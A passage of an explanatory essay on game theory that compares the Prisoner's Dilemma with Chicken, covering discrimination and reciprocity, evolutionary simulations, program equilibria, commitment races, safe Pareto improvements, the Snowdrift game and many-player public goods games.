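Calculations for a population of 100 humans gave the same general result. Unconditional generosity increased cooperation more than discrimination did when people were slow to follow payoffs, but less when they were quick to follow them. When Booker and colleagues placed the players on networks, Samaritans again produced a lot of cooperation when β was low, but barely prevented complete defection when it was high. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) modelled agents that make offers to humans. Agents that adjusted their offers to the receiver's strategy also did better than unconditionally fair ones when selection was strong.

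The main results assume that the agents recognise everybody perfectly, and discrimination depends heavily on that assumption. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent rewards cooperation only if it is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. If it recognised 80% of cooperators but trusted 65% of defectors, as in the earlier calculation from people's guesses, the gap would be only 15 points, and no number of such agents would make cooperation earn more than defection. The model also leaves out the agents' own earnings. A Samaritan gets 0 from every defector it meets, so somebody has to be willing to pay for it.

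### A habit suited to repeated encounters

Neither detection nor reputation explains why so many people gave money to anonymous strangers online. One possible explanation is that people do not fully believe, or do not act as though they believe, that an encounter is single and private. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of the many people who tip in a foreign restaurant they never plan to visit again, although the waiter cannot repay them and nobody at home will hear about it.

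Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that natural selection would produce cooperation in single encounters even if it rewarded only reciprocity between pairs. Nobody can be certain that an encounter will be the only one, so people sometimes misjudge it. Someone who treats the start of a relationship as a single encounter may lose all the relationship's benefits, while someone who makes the opposite mistake risks only one unreturned favour.

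To test this, Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation they paired the agents at random, and in the main examples half the pairs met only once. Each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher for pairs that met repeatedly, though the ranges for the two kinds of pair overlapped. The agent correctly inferred from the cue which kind of pair it was more likely to be in, then either played Tit for Tat or defected throughout.

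Following standard theory, the agents started out defecting whenever they believed an encounter was single, but their probability of cooperating in that situation could evolve. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3. With moderately clear cues, an agent who believed an encounter was single had a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents evolved to cooperate in 96% of the encounters they believed to be single when repeated pairs met for an average of ten rounds, and in 87% when the average was five.

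The reason is clearest when an agent's partner will play Tit for Tat. If they meet only once, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 2. If they meet for ten rounds, mutual cooperation gives it 20, while defecting gives it 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, which is 17 less. With a 16% chance of repetition, the expected loss from defecting is 0.16 × 17 = 2.7, and the expected gain is only 0.84 × 1 = 0.84. When clearer cues reduced the chance of error to 7%, the loss was 1.2 and the gain 0.93. With this smaller margin, the agents evolved to cooperate 47% of the time.

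In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to form a belief could evolve. They became very reluctant to conclude that an encounter was single. As a result, they cooperated in about 60% of single encounters and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

These agents discriminate only after the first meeting. They cooperate with a stranger at first, and withdraw cooperation if he defects and they meet again. In an encounter that turns out to be single, a defector exploits them and they have no chance to respond. The habit survives selection despite this loss because it earns more in other encounters. This explains why someone might cooperate in single play, but it doesn't show that cooperating is the best thing to do there. If Rose were certain that she would never see Bill again, the argument would give her no reason to hand over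 her cap.

People might also learn the habit during their own lives. The review *human cooperation* attributes cooperation in anonymous single encounters to people overgeneralising strategies that work elsewhere. Some of Capraro's results fit this explanation. Participants who had taken part in more economic experiments were less likely to give everything away. Experience may have weakened the habit, or selfish people may take part in more experiments. Many of those who gave half seemed to be following a rule of thumb. Some said they wanted to be fair, although giving half did not generally make the payoffs equal.

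People also respond to signs of whether anybody will know what they did. They give less when an experiment provides stronger signs that their choices are really private, according to *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, and Sparks and colleagues cite experiments in which pictures of eyes made people more cooperative. Nobody can learn what a person did through a picture of eyes, so this looks like a response that usually protects people's reputations but sometimes occurs when their reputations are not at stake.

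### Does repetition produce the habit in the first place?

Delton's agents could only defect throughout or follow a fixed form of reciprocity, Tit for Tat in the main simulations. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) allowed more kinds of reciprocity and found that cooperation usually collapsed even when the same pairs met a hundred times. If repeated encounters do not reliably produce cooperation, they cannot explain a habit of cooperating that carries over into single encounters.

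In their game, each player has 1 unit. The first player transfers any part of it, the second responds with a transfer, and both transfers double in value. If the players could transfer only everything or nothing, the payoffs would be the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0. A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. Some players escalate by giving back more than they received if they can, while others de-escalate by giving back less.

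A third kind of player escalates when he has received little and de-escalates when he has received a lot. Efferson and colleagues call this ambiguous reciprocity. For example, he might give 0.3 after receiving nothing, 0.7 after receiving everything, and an amount in between otherwise. These players never take over for long, but they destroy cooperation among the others.

At first, escalating players with generous opening transfers spread through the population. Once they are common, everybody transfers everything, so it no longer matters how strongly anyone would escalate after a smaller transfer. A lenient player who would give 0.8 after receiving nothing earns 2 a round, as does a strict one who would give 0.1, so the population can drift by chance from strict players to lenient ones. If the lenient and strict players' responses both rise in a straight line to a full transfer, the ambiguous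 player in the example eventually earns about 2.2 a round against the lenient player but only about 1.6 against the strict one. Once there are enough lenient players, ambiguous ones can invade. De-escalating players then displace them, and transfers fall to low levels.

Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Cooperation lasted only when Efferson and colleagues ruled out ambiguous strategies from the start, and they saw no biological reason to do so. Delton's team had checked that their result survived accidental defections, but this is different from testing whether it survives ambiguous strategies.

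Competition between groups is the best-known rival explanation. Selfish people do better than cooperative people within a group, but a group with many cooperators may defeat one with few. In the simulations, this too was enough for cooperation to evolve only when three conditions held together. No more than 8 of each group's 24 members could move to other groups in each generation, so that groups stayed different. The richer group had to be very likely to win a contest. And people had to compete before they moved, or else they took the gains from cooperation with them to other groups.

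When the same pairs met repeatedly within groups and the groups also competed, cooperation often evolved in conditions where neither repetition nor group competition could support it alone. The level of cooperation was often far higher than the sum of what the two produced separately. Repetition made high cooperation possible, but that cooperation was fragile, and competition between groups protected it when drift and ambiguous players would otherwise have destroyed it. The groups did not need to differ much for this to happen, as only about 4 to 7% of the variation in strategies was between groups.

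The players who evolved under both mechanisms opened generously and escalated with members of their own group, but opened with small transfers and de-escalated with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues then had members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play a single round of the game. First movers gave much more to members of their own group. Second movers escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as the combined model had predicted. Neither mechanism alone reliably predicted this pattern.

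The experiment is better evidence of how people discriminate than of why they came to do so, since societies could also teach their members to treat insiders and outsiders differently. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* cites evidence that people who favour their own group do so because they expect its members to reciprocate, which they could have learned from experience. Still, when people in a single encounter cannot read a stranger's character and have heard nothing about him, his group membership helps them predict whether they are likely to meet again and whether he is likely to cooperate. But it also leads them to withhold cooperation from outsiders who would have returned it.

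## Why discrimination works differently in Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who refuses to cooperate with a defector protects himself and deters defection at the same time. In Chicken, the refusal still deters defectors, but it hurts the player who refuses.

Let Rose and Bill be the two farmers behind the dike, with Chicken's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. When Bill stays at home, Rose gets 1 by working and 0 by staying at home too. If she punishes him, she loses the difference, S − P.

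### What it costs to refuse a defector

Suppose again that players from a large population meet at random and can read each other perfectly. Write u for the share of unconditional cooperators, c for conditional cooperators and d for unconditional defectors. In Chicken their average payoffs are

- unconditional cooperator: 2 − d
- conditional cooperator: 2 − 2d
- unconditional defector: 3u

The two cooperators' formulas in Chicken are swapped from those in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same three types, because a conditional cooperator now loses a point each time he meets a defector instead of saving one.

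In a population of 90% conditional cooperators and 10% defectors, the conditional cooperators average 1.8 and the defectors get nothing, so deterrence works. But a newcomer who cooperates with everybody would average 1.9, because he benefits from the deterrence without helping to punish defectors. As unconditional cooperators multiply, defectors find people to exploit, and they earn more than conditional cooperators once there are more than twice as many unconditional cooperators as conditional ones.

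In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the conditional cooperators eventually drove the defectors out of a population that began with 40% unconditional cooperators, 30% defectors and 30% conditional cooperators. In Chicken, the same starting population gives average payoffs of 1.7 to unconditional cooperators, 1.4 to conditional cooperators and 1.2 to defectors. If each type again grows in proportion to its payoff, the defectors shrink to about 19%, then recover as the conditional cooperators disappear. The population ends up half unconditional cooperators and half defectors, with both types averaging 1.5.

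Conditional cooperators can win if they start with a larger share of the population. If they start at 80% and the other types at 10% each, defectors average only 0.3 and die out before the unconditional cooperators gain much ground. The two kinds of cooperator then earn 2 each and their shares drift. Once unconditional cooperators pass two-thirds, a newly arrived defector earns more than 2. The threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma was one half, so a cooperative population is somewhat harder to invade in Chicken. But after an invasion, selection favours unconditional cooperators, who yield to defectors, over conditional cooperators, who resist them.

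Two players who know nothing about each other also average 1.5 in single-play Chicken if each tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. If Bill cooperates with probability x, Rose averages 1 + x by cooperating and 3x by defecting. These are equal when x is 1/2, so neither player gains by abandoning the coin. A discriminating rule has to average more than 1.5 to improve on this baseline.

Misreading people does less harm in Chicken. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two conditional cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time and that a defector fools a conditional cooperator 20% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperators did worse than defectors unless they made up more than 29% of the population. In Chicken, they do better than defectors whatever their share. When they are a tenth of the population and everybody else defects, they average 0.36 and the defectors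 0.06. This is because two defectors get 0 each, while a cooperator who mistakes a defector for another cooperator gets 1 instead of the 0 he would have got by recognising him.

It is odd for a discriminating player to profit from his mistakes, which suggests that he is comparing himself with the wrong player. A player who yields to everyone always gets at least 1.

### Promises and threats

Philipps distinguishes the games by the best way to get the other player to cooperate, which is to make a promise beforehand in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a threat in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Bill threatens to keep his cap, Rose will keep hers. In Chicken, if he threatens to stay away from the dike and she believes him, she will work on it alone.

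Threats are more reliable than promises. A credible threat in Chicken works on somebody who cares only about her own payoff, because yielding is her best reply. A credible promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because Rose gets 3 by keeping her cap if Bill is certain to hand over his. Philipps says only that a person who acts in a morally sound way will respond to such a promise. To influence a selfish person, Bill would have to make his cooperation depend on hers, as FairBot does. An unconditional promise to work on the dike harms the person who makes it, because Rose can then stay in bed.

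Blackmail can have the same structure. In an example from *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, the victim can give in or refuse, and if the blackmailer carries out the threat after a refusal, both sides lose ten units. The comparison fails if the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out the threat, but according to the essay this should be rare, because the blackmailer nearly always has something better to do with the time. Parfit's islander, who threatened to blow up two people for a coconut, made this kind of threat, though the prize was unusually small compared with the harm threatened.

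Philipps applies Chicken both to competitors who can ruin each other and to people who have to maintain something they share. Competitors defect by doing something, such as driving straight on, while the farmers defect by doing nothing. One situation can turn into the other. When too many people drive into a city at rush hour, nobody gets through. The city can build a good public transport system, but if enough passengers dodge the fares, the system collapses.

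He concluded that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in situations like Chicken than in those like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because fewer kinds of conduct in Chicken are both moral and rational.

### The bully

There are four ways to respond to another player's expected move, and Philipps gives each of them a different name in each game:

| Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Name in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Name in Chicken |
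|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | the naive | the soft |
| cooperate | defect | the reliable | the righteous |
| defect | cooperate | the inconsistent | the bully |
| defect | defect | the cautious | the tough |

The reliable player, who deserves our esteem, becomes the righteous player in Chicken. Philipps has mixed feelings about the righteous player and compares him to a driver who enters a crossing on a green light although he can see another car coming from the side. The driver is within his rights, and if everybody knew he would do this, fewer people might run red lights.

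The bully defects against players who will cooperate and cooperates with players who will defect. Cooperating with a defector would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the bully's move is the best reply in both cases. Gauthier's straightforward maximizer, who chooses the move with the highest payoff on each occasion, is an unconditional defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a bully in Chicken.

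In the population that settled at half soft and half tough players, everyone averaged 1.5. A single bully joining it would average 2, while a single righteous player would average only 1. So bullies spread, and they soon start meeting each other.

When two bullies meet, their rules are satisfied only if one defects and the other yields. The rules don't determine which one yields, because each bully is waiting to find out whether the other is soft or tough. Two imitators also have two possible outcomes, but both prefer mutual cooperation, whereas each bully wants the other to yield.

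Philipps lets one of them escape by moving up a level, to a rule that responds to the other player's rule instead of his move. This second-degree bully defects against a simple bully, who then yields. He cooperates with a righteous player, because a righteous player cannot be bullied. Here is how he treats the four simpler types, next to the reciprocal cooperator that Danielson proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

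| The other player's rule | Reciprocal cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Second-degree bully in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 3 |
| Imitate | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| Do the opposite | defects, gets 3 | defects, gets 3 |
| Always defect | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 1 |

The rules differ in one entry. Philipps attributes their similarity to how they are derived, since his method of splitting and recombining rules produces the reciprocal cooperator from Gauthier's rule and the bully's. A simpler explanation is that each rule gets the highest payoff anyone could get from each of the four simpler types in its own game, and the best reply differs between the two games only against a player who always defects.

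Like the second-degree bully, the reciprocal cooperator treats conditional cooperators well because he can't get more out of them.

If the other bully also moves up a level, their rules again leave the outcome undecided. Philipps's default rule, that players who follow the same undecided rule should cooperate, would give them 2 each. This default suits second-degree bullies, because their rule doesn't cover how to play against each other. For two simple bullies, it contradicts the rule it is meant to complete, since each would be soft with a soft opponent.

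Danielson insisted that Chicken mattered as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave it its own chapter in his 1992 book. Overall, his moral robots did better than amoral competitors in a tournament that included both games. The Chicken chapter is in a part on flexibility, information and acquiescence. Acquiescence, or giving way, is hardly needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The population figures suggest that it matters in Chicken because a moral robot that never gave way would lose a point each time it met a stubborn defector. It could therefore beat a more yielding rival only where there were no such defectors.

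### What readable programs can agree on

Two FairBots cooperate in Chicken just as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each player gets 2. If Bill replaces his FairBot with a program that always defects, Rose's FairBot defects too, so he gets 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and the penalty for defection is harsher than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Bill would have got 1.

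In another equilibrium, Bill's program always defects and Rose's always cooperates. She gets 1, and no other program would get her more against his. He gets 3, the most the game offers. This could not be an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Rose would get 0 when she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. In Chicken, she guarantees herself 1 by cooperating.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs therefore allows any payoffs from 3 and 1 through 2 and 2 to 1 and 3. The two farmers get 4 points in total whenever at least one of them is certain to work, so all these outcomes are equally efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation produces 4 points and one-sided cooperation only 3, which gives the players some reason to settle on the equal outcome. In Chicken the total gives them no such reason, so the choice has to depend on fairness, custom or stubbornness.

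Transparency lets each program predict what the other will do, but it doesn't determine which programs Rose and Bill should write. If Rose submits FairBot because she expects cooperation, and Bill submits a defector because he expects her to yield, both programs defect and the sea comes in, even though each program belongs to some equilibrium.

The ε-grounded program, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of its opponent, also does slightly worse here. With these payoffs, no positive ε makes it an equilibrium. Suppose Bill submits it and Rose's program defects one time in a hundred. She gains 1 point each time she defects. Bill's program copies nearly all of her defections, but each copied defection loses her only 1 point, compared with 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so she comes out slightly ahead. With ε at 0.1, she does best by defecting about 3% of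 the time, which earns her an average of 2.001 points instead of 2.

Rose can yield to defectors some of the time, so that she loses less by punishing them. Suppose her program cooperates with any program that will cooperate in return, and works on the dike with probability y if Bill's program is certain to defect. Bill then averages 3y by defecting and gets 2 by cooperating, so he does better to cooperate as long as y is below 2/3. If he defects when y = 0.6, he averages 1.8 and she averages 0.6, compared with 0 if she never yielded and 1 if she always did. She therefore gives up 0.4 of a point to deter defection instead of a whole point, though the fields still flood in 40% of these encounters.

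### The race to commit

If Bill can bind himself to stay at home before Rose decides, and she finds out in time, she will do the work and he will get 3. Being unable to yield wins the game only if the other player can still yield. *Chicken (game)* has an example from the film *Footloose*, in which Ren McCormack wins because he is stuck in his tractor and can't get off. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, Buzz can't get out of his car either, and dies.

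Chicken gives an advantage to programs that don't read their opponents. A program that always defects without reading its opponent can't be deterred by anything in the opponent's text, and an opponent that reads the defector's text and makes the best reply will give way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same defector gets a payoff of only 1 against every player that can recognise it.

So Rose and Bill each have a reason to commit first. Suppose that each can either commit to defecting now, or wait and see. If both wait, they cooperate:

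| The race | Bill waits | Bill commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Rose commits** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again, with waiting in place of cooperation. The power to commit only moves the game to an earlier moment, and if the players could commit even earlier, they would face the same payoff table then. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race. Its particular danger is that the earlier a player commits, the less he knows about whether somebody else already has.

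Having the designers submit their programs simultaneously doesn't remove the race to commit first, because they can play it out mentally beforehand. Bill may expect Rose to predict his stubbornness and write a program that yields, so he writes one that defects. If Rose reasons the same way about Bill, both submit programs that defect.

Two programs can also end up defecting against each other when both designers think their terms are fair. Suppose Rose's program requires both players to work all the time, while Bill's requires that he work only half the time because his field is smaller. Each program cooperates with anyone who accepts its terms and defects against anyone else. Neither accepts the other's terms, so both defect and get 0.

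The basic table also leaves out accidents. *Chicken (game)* describes brinkmanship as deliberately introducing a risk that the players can't fully control, so disaster can follow even if both respond rationally to the danger. For example, a player who plans to back down at the last moment may do so too late.

### Making collisions less destructive

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Theirs is safe because the players do at least as well as they would have done without it, however the bargaining turns out, so they don't have to predict the outcome. Roughly, Rose and Bill let their representatives bargain as before, but arrange for something less destructive to happen if the bargaining fails.

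Making failure less destructive is not enough. Suppose an expensive contractor can save the dike at the last minute, so that when neither farmer works, each gets 0.5 instead of 0. Their average would rise from 1.5 to 1.625 if both kept working half the time, but neither has a reason to, because staying at home is now less risky. Rose gets 1 + x by working and 3x + 0.5(1 − x) by staying at home, where x is still the probability that Bill works. These are equal when x is 1/3. In the new equilibrium, each farmer works a third of the time and averages 1.33, less than the 1.5 they averaged without the contractor. Failures are milder, but they happen in four encounters out of nine instead of one in four.

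To prevent this, the players have to keep the bargaining unchanged. Each could submit a program with an extra clause that applies only if the other program has it too. Under the clause, the programs first work out what they would have done if the contractor did not exist. If both would have defected, they call him. Otherwise, they do what they would have done without him. Rose and Bill then each get 0.5 where they would have got 0, and the same as before in all other cases.

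The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each side must be able to verify the other's clause, which is natural in a program game but much less so between people or governments. The underlying programs must bargain as though failure were still worth 0. If Bill writes a more aggressive program because he knows that the contractor will come, Rose can end up worse off than without the clause. Both sides must also agree on a substitute that they both prefer to a collision. A day's work by both Rose and Bill would be a better substitute for the flood than calling the contractor. But Bill might suggest a day's work by Rose alone, which she would also prefer to a flood, and then they would be bargaining again, although over smaller stakes.

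Research on these questions is still at an early stage. LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory*, an index of essays on an online forum, lists a 2024 essay on safe Pareto improvements that each party has an individual incentive to adopt, and a research agenda on the subject that Anthony DiGiovanni published in April 2026 for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Even a perfect scheme for safe Pareto improvements would not change how the gains are divided, so if Bill would have bullied Rose into working alone without the scheme, he would still do so with it.

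### What repetition adds

In a repeated game, Rose can respond to Bill's absence from the dike by staying at home next time. But with the payoffs used here, Tit for Tat never quite deters defection in Chicken. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, while one who always cooperates gets 2 every round. The averages are the same over many rounds, but the alternating player gets his 3 first, so he comes out ahead whenever w, the chance of another round, is less than 1.

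Permanent retaliation works better. Suppose Bill stays at home once, and Rose then refuses to work ever again. His best reply is to do all the work himself from then on, for 1 point a round. His total is 3 + w / (1 − w), compared with 2 / (1 − w) if he had gone on cooperating. Cooperating is at least as good when w is 1/2 or more, the same threshold as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because Bill now does both farmers' work, Rose gets 3 points a round, so with repetition she gains from punishing him instead of losing by it.

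This depends on Bill accepting his new position. If he keeps staying at home, the floods leave both with 0 until one of them gives in, and whoever holds out longer wins 3 points a round for as long as they remain neighbours. Rose is then back in the race to commit.

The farmers could also take turns. If Rose works this time and Bill next time, each alternates between getting 1 and 3. Neither gains by deviating, even if they don't expect to meet again, because in every round the worker's best reply is to work and the other's is to stay at home. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking turns at being exploited would give each player an average of only 1.5 and would need some further threat to sustain it.

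Researchers have studied repeated Chicken much less than the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) reviewed both games in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* and concluded that repetition probably makes players less aggressive. They cite work showing that a strategy called Pavlov can establish cooperation in either game. Pavlov repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the other gets 1 and switches to defection. After one collision, in which both get 0, they both switch back to cooperation.

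In *Dynamic Simulation of the Game of Chicken*, players learn from the outcome of the previous game. The probability that they lock into mutual cooperation changes drastically with their readiness to yield and the sizes of the temptation and the mutual loss.

Reputation can make up for what a player loses by punishing defectors. Doebeli and Hauert describe a model by Richard McElreath in which players meet a new partner each round. A player earns good standing by defecting against defectors and bad standing by cooperating with them. A strategy that defects against anyone who defects or is in bad standing, and cooperates with everybody else, often does well. With the payoffs here, a player who defects against a defector loses 1 point now compared with yielding. If he yields, he loses 1 point later for every partner who hears of it and defects in response. So he does better by defecting if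 he expects more than one such partner. But other kinds of reputation make cooperation harder in Chicken, presumably because players also benefit from being known for never backing down.

### The Snowdrift game

Biologists often study Chicken under the name of the Snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Each gains b if the road is cleared. Clearing it takes effort c, which they share if both shovel. If both cooperate by shovelling, each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither shovels, both get nothing. With b at 3 and c at 2, these are the payoffs of the farmers behind the dike. If c is between b and 2b, a driver who shovels alone does worse than if neither shovels, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

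In the Snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors can coexist without any discrimination at all, because whichever type is rarer does better. Among defectors, a lone cooperator gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. Among cooperators, a lone defector gets 3 and everyone else gets 2. According to Doebeli and Hauert, the population settles where the share of cooperators is

1 − c / (2b − c),

which is 1/2 with these payoffs. They suggest yeast as a natural example. Some cells secrete an enzyme that releases food from their surroundings, and cells that don't secrete it can eat the food too. But if no other cell makes the enzyme, a cell may do better to make it than to starve.

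The survival of some cooperation in the Snowdrift game therefore needs no explanation. The problem is that the average payoff is 1.5 when everybody could have had 2.

Discriminating strategies can close that gap, but only from some starting points. A retaliator begins by cooperating and escalates if the other player does, much like Philipps's righteous player. Doebeli and Hauert report a stable population of retaliators in which everybody ends up cooperating. The mixture of plain cooperators and defectors is also stable. When bullies enter the game, retaliators remain stable, but the other stable population becomes a mixture of bullies and unconditional defectors.

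Another strategy, Bourgeois, ignores the opponent's character. It defects when it holds the disputed territory and yields when it doesn't. If each player is equally likely to be the holder, two Bourgeois players each get 3 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2. A player who always cooperates or always defects against them averages 1.5. Two bullies who meet have no such sign of whose turn it is to yield. If both could see one, they wouldn't need to know more about each other.

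Rose and Bill could toss a single coin that they both see. If it lands heads she works, and if it lands tails he does. Neither gains by departing from this rule, and each expects 2 points from a single encounter, compared with 1.5 if they tossed separate coins. The method fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the player assigned to cooperate would do better by defecting.

Interacting mostly with similar players can serve as a crude substitute for discrimination, but it too works differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When players on a grid interact only with their neighbours and imitate the more successful ones, cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma survive by forming compact clusters in which they mostly meet each other. In the Snowdrift game, a form of Chicken, the best move is the opposite of what one's neighbours are doing, so cooperators spread in thin, branching filaments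 that defectors can exploit along a long border. Doebeli and Hauert found that interacting only with neighbours in this game leaves fewer cooperators than random mixing would, unless the cost of cooperating is very low compared with the benefit.

Doebeli and Hauert also let players choose how much to contribute. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contributions fell to zero unless something like repetition or spatial structure supported them. In the Snowdrift game, the outcome depended on how quickly costs and benefits rose with contributions. Sometimes everybody settled on a middling contribution. At other times the population first moved towards one, then split into a group that contributed a lot and another that contributed almost nothing. Doebeli and Hauert call this split the "Tragedy of the Commune" and suggest that among humans it could lead to conflict over what is fair.

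## Games with more than two players

Paying for street lights, keeping a lake clean and limiting carbon emissions all take far more than two people. Robyn Dawes, Henry Hamburger and Thomas Schelling independently extended the Prisoner's Dilemma to many players in 1973, according to *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023). Experimenters mostly study the many-player version through the public goods game.

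### Five players and a common pot

Rose, Bill, Ann, Ben and Clara have one unit each. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. An experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who kept their units. Every contributed unit therefore gives each player 0.4. If k players contribute, a contributor gets 0.4k and a free rider gets 1 + 0.4k. For Rose, this works out as follows:

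| Other contributors | Rose contributes | Rose keeps her unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.6 |

Clara gains 0.6 by keeping her unit, however many others contribute. But everyone gets 2 if all five contribute and only 1 if nobody does. If Clara is the only free rider, she gets 2.6 and the others get 1.6.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions by which Molander defined many-player Prisoner's Dilemmas in 1992, and this game meets them all. Every player gets more as more players cooperate, defection strictly dominates cooperation, and each act of cooperation raises the group's total. In general, the multiplier has to be greater than 1 and less than the number of players. (The Encyclopedia says it must be greater than 2, but that is stricter than necessary with payoffs counted in this way.)

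If the multiplier stays at 2 while the group grows, contributing becomes less attractive. In a group of a hundred, a contributor gets back only 0.02 of each unit and loses 0.98. A player who stops contributing lowers each other player's payoff by only 0.02, which is a very weak punishment.

### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some shared goods require a minimum number of contributors. Suppose five farmers live behind a dike that holds only if at least three of them work on it. If the dike holds, a farmer gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by working. If it fails, he gets 1 by staying at home and 0 by working.

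Staying at home no longer dominates. If exactly two others are going to work, Rose gets 2 by joining them and 1 by staying at home. In every other case she gains a point by staying at home. In one equilibrium nobody works, and in others exactly three farmers work. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, having exactly the required number of contributors is an equilibrium whether or not contributors get a refund when too few people contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar account of elections, in which if 25 people support a candidate who needs 13 votes, a supporter has a selfish reason to vote only if exactly 12 of the others will.

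If the dike needs all five farmers, the game is a stag hunt, since each should work if the others will. If it needs only one, the game is a volunteer's dilemma, which resembles Chicken. It is then not an equilibrium for nobody to work, because any farmer would rather do the job alone than lose his fields.

But extra potential volunteers can make a flood more likely. If all five farmers choose at random, each with the same probability of staying at home, then in equilibrium each stays at home 84% of the time and nobody works in 42% of storms. With two farmers, each would stay at home half the time and nobody would work in 25% of storms.

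The farmers could avoid this by drawing lots to decide who must work. Those chosen would then have a selfish reason to turn up, just as Rose and Bill had a selfish reason to follow their shared coin in Chicken. In the public goods game, a player chosen to contribute would still gain 0.6 by keeping the unit, so the players need some way to make each player's contribution depend on the others'.

### Punishing a free rider in a group

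Suppose Clara plans to keep her unit and the others find out in time to respond. If Rose withholds her unit, Clara's payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.2, which is still more than the 2 she would get by contributing. If Bill withholds his too, Clara gets 1.8, so free riding leaves her worse off than contributing. But Ann and Ben, who have done nothing wrong, are now the only contributors and get 0.8 each. They would have done better if nobody had contributed.

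Ann and Ben may respond by withholding their units too. According to *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, groups of three or more cooperate less and less as a repeated game goes on because nobody can punish only the free riders this way.

Mistakes in reading people also become more likely with more players. If a player in a five-player game reads each person correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, she reads all four others correctly 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. For all five players to read each other correctly, twenty judgements have to be right, which happens only 12% of the time. Two players would read each other correctly 81% of the time. For all twenty judgements to be right 90% of the time, the players would need an accuracy of about 99.5%.

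A group can make up for these errors by tolerating some apparent defectors. Suppose all five players are conditional cooperators. If each contributes only when all the others look like conditional cooperators, each contributes 66% of the time and they average 1.66. If each contributes when at least three of the others look like conditional cooperators, each contributes 95% of the time and they average 1.95.

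Tolerance also helps real defectors, however. If Clara always defects and the other four each read people with the same accuracy, the results are:

| Rule | Average if all five follow it | Clara's average if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no apparent defectors | 1.66 | 1.12 |
| Accept one apparent defector | 1.95 | 2.21 |

The strict rule deters Clara from defecting, but honest groups lose a third of what they could gain by cooperating. The tolerant rule recovers nearly all of that gain but gives her a reason to defect.

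### How tolerance turns the dilemma into Chicken

A group has to decide how many defectors to tolerate even if its members read each other perfectly. If everyone contributes only when all the others do, one determined free rider ends cooperation and everybody gets 1. If members contribute when at least three others do, the free rider gets 2.6 and the other four get 1.6 each, which is more than they would get by refusing to contribute.

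But a second player may want the same privilege. Suppose Ann, Ben and Clara each contribute whenever at least three others will, and Rose and Bill each consider free riding. If only one of them does, the remaining four still contribute. If both do, Ann, Ben and Clara each have only two fellow contributors, so they stop:

| | Bill contributes | Bill free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose contributes** | 2, 2 | 1.6, 2.6 |
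| **Rose free-rides** | 2.6, 1.6 | 1, 1 |

This is Chicken, since mutual defection is now the worst outcome for each of them. In the underlying public goods game, Rose always gains 0.6 by keeping her unit. Here she loses 0.6 by keeping it if Bill keeps his, because her contribution decides whether three other people contribute.

If Rose and Bill cannot coordinate, they are in equilibrium when each contributes half the time, and cooperation collapses in 25% of games. If all five players can choose between the tolerant rule and free riding, there is an equilibrium in which each free-rides 20% of the time. Cooperation then collapses in 26% of games, and the average payoff is 1.66.

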